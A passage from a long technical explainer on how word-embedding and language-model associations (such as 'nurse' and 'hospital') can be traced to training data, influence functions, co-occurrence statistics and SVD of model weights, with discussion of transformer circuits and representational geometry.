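Context vectors make the biggest difference to someone who has only a file, but even with them, a pair's score is hard to interpret without knowing one setting. In word2vec, this is k, the number of false pairs per real pair. A score of 0 means that the pair occurs as often as chance predicts if k is 1, but 15 times as often if k is 15. Comparisons between pairs don't depend on k, because log k is subtracted from every score and cancels. If "nurse" scores 1.5 higher with "hospital" than with "concert", the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is about 4.5 times as high for "hospital".

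The counts show whether an association was in the text or was introduced by compression, as the one between "nurse" and "patient" was in the four-word table. However, a count of 19 could come from nineteen reporters who each wrote about nurses in hospitals or from one reporter who did so nineteen times, and somebody has to read the sentences to find out which.

Someone who has the corpus still needs the settings. The neighbours of "florida" were cities or states depending on how Levy and Goldberg defined a context, so nobody can rebuild the right table of counts without that definition. A list of every sentence that contains both "nurse" and "hospital" also doesn't show how much each sentence affected the vectors.

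### Which documents produce an association

The obvious way to measure one article's effect is to delete it, train again and compare the results. For a newspaper archive, this would take over a million training runs. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, found a way to estimate the effect without retraining. They used GloVe, which first builds a table of counts X and then minimises

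the sum over all pairs of f(X) × (w · c + a + b − log X)²

Here w and c are the word and context vectors, a and b are constants for the word and the context, and f(X) is a weight that rises with the count until it reaches 1 at a count of 100. Deleting a document just means subtracting its counts from the table. Brunet and colleagues then hold the context vectors and the constants fixed, as Vallebueno and colleagues later did for their confidence intervals, and a standard formula estimates how each word vector moves:

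new vector ≈ old vector − (curvature of the penalty)⁻¹ × (change in its slope)

This is an influence function, a statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model responds to a small change in its data.

Suppose each word's vector is a single number, and "nurse" has two contexts, "hospital" with a count of 200 and "ward" with a count of 100. Suppose also that both context vectors are 1 and all the constants are 0. The best value for "nurse" is the average of log 200 and log 100, which is 4.95. Deleting an article that contains ten "nurse" and "hospital" pairs lowers the first count to 190. The slope then changes by 0.103 and the curvature is 4, so the formula lowers the vector by 0.026 to 4.93. Retraining with the same context vectors would give exactly this answer. In the newspaper model, the curvature for each word is a 200-by-200 table. If the context vectors and constants could also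 change, the curvature would be a single table with about 86 million rows and columns.

To test the estimates, Brunet and colleagues used the effect size of the Word Embedding Association Test. One test compared science and arts words by their association with male and female words. The other compared musical instruments and weapons by their association with pleasant and unpleasant words. The table gives each score with its standard deviation across ten training runs on the same text, and the squared correlation (r²) between the estimated scores and those from retraining:

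| | Simple English Wikipedia | *New York Times*, 1987–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 29,344 | 1,412,846 |
| Words of text | 17 million | 976 million |
| Numbers per word vector | 75 | 200 |
| Science and arts score | 0.957 (±0.150) | 1.14 (±0.124) |
| Instruments and weapons score | 0.108 (±0.213) | 1.32 (±0.056) |
| r² for science and arts | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| r² for instruments and weapons | 0.993 | 0.997 |

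They could not test the estimates for single documents. The most influential *Times* articles each changed the science and arts score by an estimated half a percent or so, while the score varied by about 11% between runs on identical text. They therefore removed sets of 10 to 10,000 documents and retrained five times for each set. Each correlation was calculated from ten sets that the method had picked for their large effects. The estimates are very good for groups of influential documents but are unchecked for any single article. The estimates also understated the change when a removal reversed the bias.

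The method picks out documents that affect the score. Of the 40 sets it chose, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets, which is about what chance would produce. Removing 1,000 *Times* articles, or 0.07% of the archive, reversed the science and arts score. The same articles also affected other models. After Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, the score in CBOW, the other main version of word2vec, fell from 1.35 to 0.11.

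The effects of most of the 50 most influential *Times* articles made sense. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the link between men and science, and an article on the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. But some contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms alongside male or female words. A search for sentences with both a science word and a gendered word would have missed them. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, because a few documents can move a rare word's vector a long way. "Nurse" and "hospital" are common in a newspaper, so changing their association would probably take many articles.

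Brunet and colleagues also looked for influential documents using only the counts. They calculated how deleting each document would change the bias score in a table of positive PMI. Removing the ten Wikipedia articles that this method ranked as contributing most to the science and arts bias reduced GloVe's score by 4%, whereas removing the ten identified by the influence function reduced it by 40%. Tracing an association in a particular set of vectors therefore requires the training objective as well as the counts.

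The same calculation should work for "nurse" and "hospital", since it accepts any score that varies smoothly with the vectors, including a cosine. But because it holds the context vectors fixed, it estimates an effect of exactly zero for any article that mentions neither word. In full training, such an article could change the context vectors and so move both words' vectors. The close match with retraining doesn't rule this out, because every article the method chose contained at least one of the test words. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) nevertheless regards the match as strong evidence that the estimates are trustworthy, and bases a method for reducing bias on them.

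### Removing the sentences that state a relation

If a model learns that Madrid is the capital of Spain from sentences that mention both, deleting those sentences should destroy the association. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested this by retraining models in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*. Their main corpus was 3 billion words of web text, and most of their models were 300-dimensional CBOW. They set aside a fifth of the sentences as replacements. For each relation, they replaced every sentence that contained both words of a known pair with two of the reserved sentences, each containing one of the words, so that the words stayed about as frequent as before. In a harsher version, they replaced every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's list, such as "Spain" and "Paris".

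The table gives the percentage of analogies that the models answered correctly:

| Relation | Original corpus | Without related pairs | Without any two words from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 32.7 | 33.6 |
| Currencies | 8.7 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| US cities and states | 14.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Family (mostly male and female pairs) | 91.1 | 82.0 | 72.9 |
| Nationalities | 86.4 | 81.7 | 83.1 |
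| Average, including common capitals | 51.9 | 43.9 | 42.7 |

On a second benchmark with 20 relations, the average fell from 18.3% to 16.0% in the harsher version. Chiang and colleagues conclude that sentences containing both words are not the main source of these regularities. They suggest that the model learns features of each word separately, so "Madrid" still has the features of a busy European city with government buildings.

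When asked what is to Spain as Canberra is to Australia, a model trained without the paired sentences put Barcelona and Valencia first and Madrid fifth. It still linked Spain with its cities but distinguished the capital from the others less well. Accuracy fell by about a third on world capitals and by more than a third on US cities and states. The general relation survives quite well, but a specific association can depend heavily on sentences that state it. Noise may also explain some of the loss. When Korchinski and colleagues erased the cells for related pairs from the table of counts, they introduced noisy components that spoiled the analogies in models with many dimensions.

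The experiment removed only the pairs on the benchmark lists, so other examples of each relation stayed in the corpus. Even so, the results suggest that "nurse" would keep much of its association with women even without every sentence that mentions both. Its score with "hospital" would probably fall further without their shared sentences, because that score approximates how often the two words occur together. It probably would not fall to the level of unrelated words, since both words would still occur with "doctor", "patient" and "ward".

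Deleting and retraining is the most direct test of where an association comes from, but it is slow. Chiang and colleagues trained 184 models, which took about 83 days on a 48-core machine. Influence functions are much faster, but their accuracy depends on how well their assumptions hold.

### Tracing associations in neural networks

Researchers now use similar methods to trace what language models have learned, the simplest of which is to search for matching text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes OLMoTrace, which finds long passages of a model's output that also occur in its training data. In one Chinese story, it traced a sentence about a little princess and her pet fox to the pretraining corpus. For word vectors, the equivalent is to search for sentences in which "nurse" occurs near "hospital". Both searches find text that could have produced the result, but they don't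 measure whether it did.

Influence functions are meant to measure this, but their assumptions suit GloVe much better than language models. Once the context vectors are fixed, the penalty for each GloVe word is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. A neural network's penalty has a more complicated shape, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum. For this reason, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, treats a sentence's score as a measure of how the model would respond if the sentence were given more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

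In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether the training examples that influence functions score highest are the ones that teach a model a grammatical pattern or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They separated the training sentences that contained the pattern or fact and trained language models with and without them. If only the model that had seen those sentences got the pattern or fact right, the sentences were evidently its source, and a good tracing method should find them. The examples that influence functions picked were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. Their relevance also varied with the task, the size of the model and the version of the method.

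Earlier results are similarly mixed. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, a 2025 study found that a plain keyword search was better than one of the leading influence methods at finding passages that state a fact. Another study found a supporting document among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases. Some of these failures may not be errors. A 2025 study found that language models can recall some facts without a matching co-occurrence in their training data, and attributed this partly to what the models had learned from related facts. The models of Chiang and colleagues could still answer many questions about capitals without any sentence that stated the answer.

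### Whether the learning rule explains what it learned

In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges makes the same point as Lillicrap and Kording, that people can know a network's whole recipe without understanding the solution that training finds. Gyges compares calling a network "just statistics" to calling a river just water, which is true but gives almost no information about any particular river.

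A program with every word association written in by hand would be as long and as hard to read as the table it replaced. A program that learns the associations can have short, clear code and still produce a file of unlabelled numbers. Designers can make the result easier to read by choosing a different learning rule, as Murphy and colleagues did with non-negative sparse vectors.

People on both sides of this argument may overestimate the importance of the training steps. Gyges points out that nobody can read a language model's training code and predict which poem it will write. For word vectors, one can come close to such a prediction with the co-occurrence counts as well. Karkada and colleagues calculated vectors from the counts and a simplified objective, without training, and these did nearly as well as trained ones. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*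 (2023) reaches a compatible result by a different method, proving that analogies arise largely from the co-occurrence statistics in any model that pulls together the vectors of words that occur together and pushes other vectors apart.

Someone who has the counts and the objective can explain most of the matrix without following the training updates, so understanding the algorithm and understanding the matrix are not entirely separate alternatives.

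### When the training steps matter

Early stopping is the clearest exception. Weaker components grow later in training, so if the link between "nurse" and "hospital" depended on a weak component, a model that stopped early would hardly contain it, even though an investigator would predict the full link from the counts and the objective. The investigator would also need to know when training stopped.

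Training word2vec for a reasonable time also leaves it far from the PMI table that would minimise its penalty. Karkada and colleagues attribute this gap to the penalty's lowest region, which they describe as extremely wide and shallow. They consider the gap the main reason why compressing the PMI table after the fact describes word2vec so poorly.

The starting values also help determine which of the equally good stretched and sheared versions training reaches. The theory assumes tiny starting values, but in experiments it also matched training from word2vec's usual ones quite well, so this dependence may seldom matter in practice.

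Unequal weights on the errors can also make a direct calculation impossible. Karkada and colleagues can solve the case of equal weights and the case in which each pair's weight is the product of two numbers, one for each word. In the second case, one multiplies each row and column of their target table by the square root of its word's number, factorises the result, and reverses the scaling. For other weights, the practical way to find out what training produces is to run it.

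Nobody has to follow the training steps one by one, because the stored matrix already contains their outcome. But you can't tell from the matrix how much of that outcome was due to chance. On Simple English Wikipedia, the instruments and weapons score averaged 0.108 across runs with a standard deviation of 0.213, so a single run could easily have linked either group with pleasant words. Anyone with the corpus and the settings can check for this by training several times.

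## How far the findings carry over to language models

A language model such as Google's Gemma predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. Like a full word2vec model, it has two tables with one vector per token. The input table turns each token of a text into a vector, and a stack of layers combines these into a hidden vector for the text so far. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the hidden vector and that token's vector in the output table. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

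Without the layers, this would be another low-rank factorisation, and the methods for reading word vectors would apply almost unchanged.

### A language model without layers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, start with this case. (Transformers are the design behind nearly all current language models.) The hidden vector is then just the input vector of the current token, so

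score of b after a = input vector of a · output vector of b

A transformer with no layers can use only the current token, so the best it can do is approximate the logarithm of how often one token follows another. Elhage and colleagues note the parallel with Levy and Goldberg's result for early word vectors. Two tables of the size Gemma 2 2B uses, with 2,304 numbers for each of 256,000 tokens, would contain 1.2 billion numbers and represent 65.5 billion scores, one for each ordered pair of tokens.

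The link to PMI is

log P(b | a) = PMI(a, b) + log P(b)

where the PMI counts only pairs in which b comes directly after a. The phrase "nurse hospital" hardly ever occurs, so "hospital" would score low after "nurse" no matter how many sentences mention both. The last term also gives common tokens high scores after almost anything. Something similar happens in full-sized models. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found that in many modern language models a few coordinates of the last hidden vector are extreme for most inputs. These coordinates serve to predict frequent words, and the other coordinates can cancel them when a frequent word would not fit. A prominent axis in a language model may therefore reflect word frequency instead of a topic.

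The product of the two tables is still part of a full transformer. Each layer adds its result to a running total that begins with the input vector, so the input vector has a direct path to the output table. According to Elhage and colleagues, this path often supplies next-word statistics that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a full model, multiplying the two tables therefore gives only the part of an association's strength that the layers don't supply.

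### What one attention layer adds

Each attention layer has several heads that independently move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with one attention layer and no other layers is equivalent to the next-word table plus a set of "skip-trigrams", each made up of an earlier token, the current token and the next token. For example, in "the hospital hired another", a head could carry information from "hospital" to "another" and raise the score of "nurse" as the next token.

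Each attention head amounts to two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One determines how much the current token attends to each earlier token. The other determines how much attending to an earlier token raises the score of each possible next token. Both tables have low rank because a head often works with only 64 or 128 numbers per token.

The second table has an entry for "hospital" and "nurse", which anyone with the file can calculate by multiplying the input vector, the head's matrices and the output vector. This is a specific association in the same sense as a word2vec score. But its effect in a sentence is the entry multiplied by the attention that "hospital" receives, and a head's attention to all the tokens adds up to 1. If the entry is 2 and "hospital" receives half of the attention, the score of "nurse" rises by 1, and "nurse" becomes 2.7 times as likely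 relative to a token that the head doesn't affect. If other words receive nine tenths of the attention, the factor is 1.2.

### Circles and maps

Word2vec's vectors follow closely from the table M* of normalised co-occurrence. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* uses this to explain shapes that researchers had found in the hidden vectors of language models, where the months form a circle and the years a curve.

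Four seasons are enough to show the argument. Suppose that each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons before and after it, and −1 with the opposite season. Two numbers per season reproduce the whole table:

- winter (1, 0)
- spring (0, 1)
- summer (−1, 0)
- autumn (0, −1)

The dot product of winter and summer is −1, and that of winter and spring is 0, as required. The four points lie on a circle, although the table contains only calendar distances.

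In general, if associations depend only on distance around a cycle, the components are waves that rise and fall a whole number of times per cycle. For months, the strongest pair of waves has one cycle a year, and these two components draw the circle. Faster waves add ripples. If the association fades exponentially with distance, the size of the wave with n cycles a year is proportional to

1 / √(1 + (πσn)²)

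where σ measures, in half-years, how slowly the association fades. With σ = 1, the second wave is about half the size of the first and the third about a third.

Years don't form a cycle, so their vectors form an open curve. In vectors from Wikipedia, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles describe those years. For US states, the strongest components change gradually across the map.

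The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 2B by recording the hidden vectors at the last token of short prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The vectors for the months formed a loop, those for the years formed an open curve, and the components for the 48 contiguous states resembled those from the theory. EmbeddingGemma, which produces vectors for whole texts, gave a similar result for the states. Some features of Gemma's vectors came from how it splits text into tokens. Each digit is a separate token, so the vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar. The researchers left out the first component for the states because it mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest.

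In word vectors, the months still form a loop after every month-month entry is erased. Even without those entries, a table of just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words is enough to recover the calendar order. A seasonal word is one like "ski", which one would expect near "December" more often than near "August". Number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not work in place of the seasonal words. The experiment changed the counts behind the word vectors, not Gemma's training text, so it doesn't show that Gemma's loop would survive the same treatment.

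### Categories within categories

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply similar reasoning to categories. They use WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, so that "bird" comes under "animal" and "animal" under "organism". On average, the association between two words falls with the number of steps between them in this tree. For organisms, the fitted curve is

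association = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps)

"Animal" and "bird" are one step apart, which gives 0.57. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart (0.17), and "bird" and "flower" are four (0.01). Applied to the seven words organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish, the curve gives these leading components:

| Component | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.47 | Neither branch from the other, since all seven words have the same sign |
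| Second | 2.71 | Plants from animals |
| Third and fourth | 1.80 each | Flower from tree, and bird from fish |

With two components, "bird" and "fish" have identical vectors. Nava and Wyart prove that broad divisions come before finer ones in any complete tree with two branches at each fork, provided the association is positive and falls with distance.

They then sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each starting word, leaving out ambiguous words. They compared the leading directions predicted by the theory with those of the actual vectors. Both word2vec-style vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B matched the theory substantially better than vectors with shuffled labels did. Gemma's result was similar with and without whitening.

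These findings bear on a disagreement about why language models represent categories as they do. Park and colleagues proposed that the difference between "bird" and "animal" is at right angles to "animal" because this lets a model switch from birds to fish without changing how strongly it represents animals. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors they built from the fitted curve alone, where the angles serve no function. The right angles are therefore poor evidence of a special mechanism for categories.

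However, the match doesn't prove that Gemma's geometry comes from pair counts. The proof requires only a table in which association falls with distance in the tree, so vectors that matched the tree for some other reason would pass the same test. The same is true of the circle of months.

Both theories also describe averages. Nava and Wyart allow each pair of words to deviate from the average for its distance, but ignore these deviations in their main proofs. The curve gives "bird" and "fish" the same 0.17 whether or not the corpus often mentions birds eating fish. A specific association is often such a deviation, so a theory that explains how a whole category is arranged may not explain the link between two of its members.

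### What next-word training learns first

Language models learn from contexts of many words, which a table of word pairs leaves out. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) therefore studies a table with a row for each word and a column for each distinct context in the training text. Each entry starts as 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise, and the column's average is then subtracted. In a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a context followed by 40 different words has entries of 0.96 for those words and −0.04 for the rest.

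The analysis assumes that training can set the hidden vectors directly, without layers to compute them. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words and training continues indefinitely, the output and hidden vectors approach the SVD factors of a limiting score table, apart from a rotation and their overall length. The singular values are split evenly between the two sets of vectors, as they are under a small penalty on the vectors' lengths. The analysis approximates the limiting table with the centred table of zeros and ones, which is proved to work in symmetric cases and supported by experiments in others.

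In this limit, a word that followed a context once counts as much as one that followed it a thousand times, which would erase most of what PMI measures. Real language models usually have far fewer dimensions than tokens and are trained for a finite time, so the result does not imply that they ignore frequency.

With a simplified squared-error objective, the analysis also predicts that the model learns stronger components first, as in the theory of word2vec, and that the time to learn each component is inversely proportional to its singular value. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The model distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned narrower groups, such as organisms that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

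In tests on ordinary text, most single components had no clear meaning, so several were combined. With five components, each word has one of 32 patterns of plus and minus signs, and words with the same pattern form a group. In the organism data, one sign on the first component picks out animals. Adding a sign on the second narrows the group to mammals, and adding one on the fourth narrows it to cats.

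The data for ordinary text covered 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from children's stories, and the same numbers from Wikipedia articles. Words with the same pattern over the leading five to seven components formed groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. These words also fitted the contexts that shared their pattern. For example, contexts ending in "was so" or "was very" matched a group of descriptive adjectives. The output vectors of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, also formed groups with recognisable themes.

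Zhao and Thrampoulidis judged the groups by eye from the 40 most typical members, which is weaker evidence than a word-intrusion test. A shared pattern, like a shared axis, gives only a category, not the relation between two words.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that broad categories also appear early in larger models. They studied copies of the Pythia language models saved during training. Between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, the output table reorganised, and simple classifiers could then recognise WordNet categories, such as animals, from its vectors. This fits the prediction that broad distinctions come first, but He and colleagues did not test whether the order follows the singular values.

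### Reading the weights by SVD

Some researchers apply SVD to the weights of a finished model and list the tokens with the highest values on each axis, as others do with word vectors. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, did this for the output tables of three language models. The code has five lines and requires no text. Miyashita took the 20 top tokens on each of the 30 leading axes and measured the average cosine between them:

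| Model | Tokens × dimensions | A highly coherent axis | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 × 2,880 | Punctuation and words such as "the" and "for" | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 × 2,304 | English spelled with the old long s | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 × 1,536 | Korean characters | 0.64 |

Other axes also had themes, including software terms in GPT-OSS and adverbs such as "ironically" and "obviously" in Gemma. SVD can therefore find some readable axes in a language model without running it, but the explanations for these axes are less certain.

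Miyashita infers from the long-s axis that Gemma's training text contains a large volume of old printed books. But Miyashita also suggests that tokens missing from the training text end up with vectors that point in the same direction. Old spellings are rare, so their high cosines could also mean that the training text contains very few of them.

The method also has two technical weaknesses. The code lists only one end of each axis, although SVD leaves the signs arbitrary and the other end may have its own theme. It also doesn't subtract the average output vector from the table, so the first axis may partly reflect this shared vector. In a standard language model, adding the same vector to every token's output vector changes all the scores equally, which doesn't affect the predicted probabilities. Nava and Wyart subtract the average first, as do He and colleagues.

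Miyashita also reports that Qwen's output table has axes with offensive vocabulary, which the paper doesn't print, and that these axes remain after the training that turns the base model into an assistant. This shows the vectors are still there, but not that the assistant uses the words, since changes in its layers could keep the words' scores low.

A further test looked for "glitch tokens", which make models behave erratically. It flagged 9,819 tokens in GPT-OSS, or 4.88% of the vocabulary, including one that users had already identified. Miyashita acknowledges that the method still needs testing against lists of known glitch tokens, so nobody can yet tell how many of the others are false alarms.

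Results for attention heads are also mixed. *Traveling Words* (2023) lists the top words on both sides of each axis for individual heads. In one head, the eleventh axis has American football terms on both sides ("Bills" and "Texans" on one, "Chargers" and "Packers" on the other), and the fifteenth is about baseball. But the first axis of the same head has word fragments such as "shenan" and "cryst" on one side and pieces of website code on the other.

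Some of the axes may be muddled because their singular values are nearly equal. A 64-dimensional head also has at most 64 axes, so if it has learned more than 64 themes, some themes must share an axis.

### Where the parallel stops

A word2vec file can include the context vectors, but no file could include all of a language model's hidden vectors, because every possible text has its own. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁴ texts of ten tokens. The model computes each hidden vector only when it runs on a text. Examining only the output table is therefore much like examining a word2vec file without context vectors. As in word2vec, the scores alone don't determine the cosines between output vectors.

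The hidden vectors also separate meanings that a single word vector has to combine. "May" is both a month and a verb, which distorts its word vector so much that *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* leaves it out when calculating the axes of the months' circle. In Gemma, a prompt can make clear that "May" is a month, and the arrangement of the months' vectors then becomes more circular through the layers. Similarly, a language model can represent "nurse" differently in "the nurse arrived" and "nurse a grudge", whereas word2vec has one vector for both.

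The output table can even obscure information in a hidden vector. In an example from He and colleagues, "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", but early in training one Pythia model gave "is" a higher score. When they combined the same hidden vector with the output table from the end of training, "are" scored higher. Classifiers could also distinguish singular from plural subjects in the hidden vectors before the model's own output reflected the difference. In small models trained from scratch, speeding up learning in the output table alone closed this gap sooner. An association that seems absent from a model's predictions may therefore already be present in its layers, at least early in training.

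Besides attention, most transformers have layers that process each position with a nonlinear function. In an attention-only model with one layer, the score of "nurse" is a sum of contributions from separate paths, which researchers can examine one at a time. A nonlinear layer can respond to "hospital" and "night" together differently than it responds to either word alone, so "hospital" may not have a separate contribution. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out of most of their analysis, reported much less success in understanding them, and said they were still a very long way from fully reverse engineering large models.

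How strongly a language model associates "nurse" with "women" depends on the context. One can compare the model's scores for "she" and "he" as the next word after "The nurse said that", but the difference may shrink or reverse after "The nurse shaved his beard and said that". Averaging over many sentences gives a single number, but it depends on which sentences the investigator chose.
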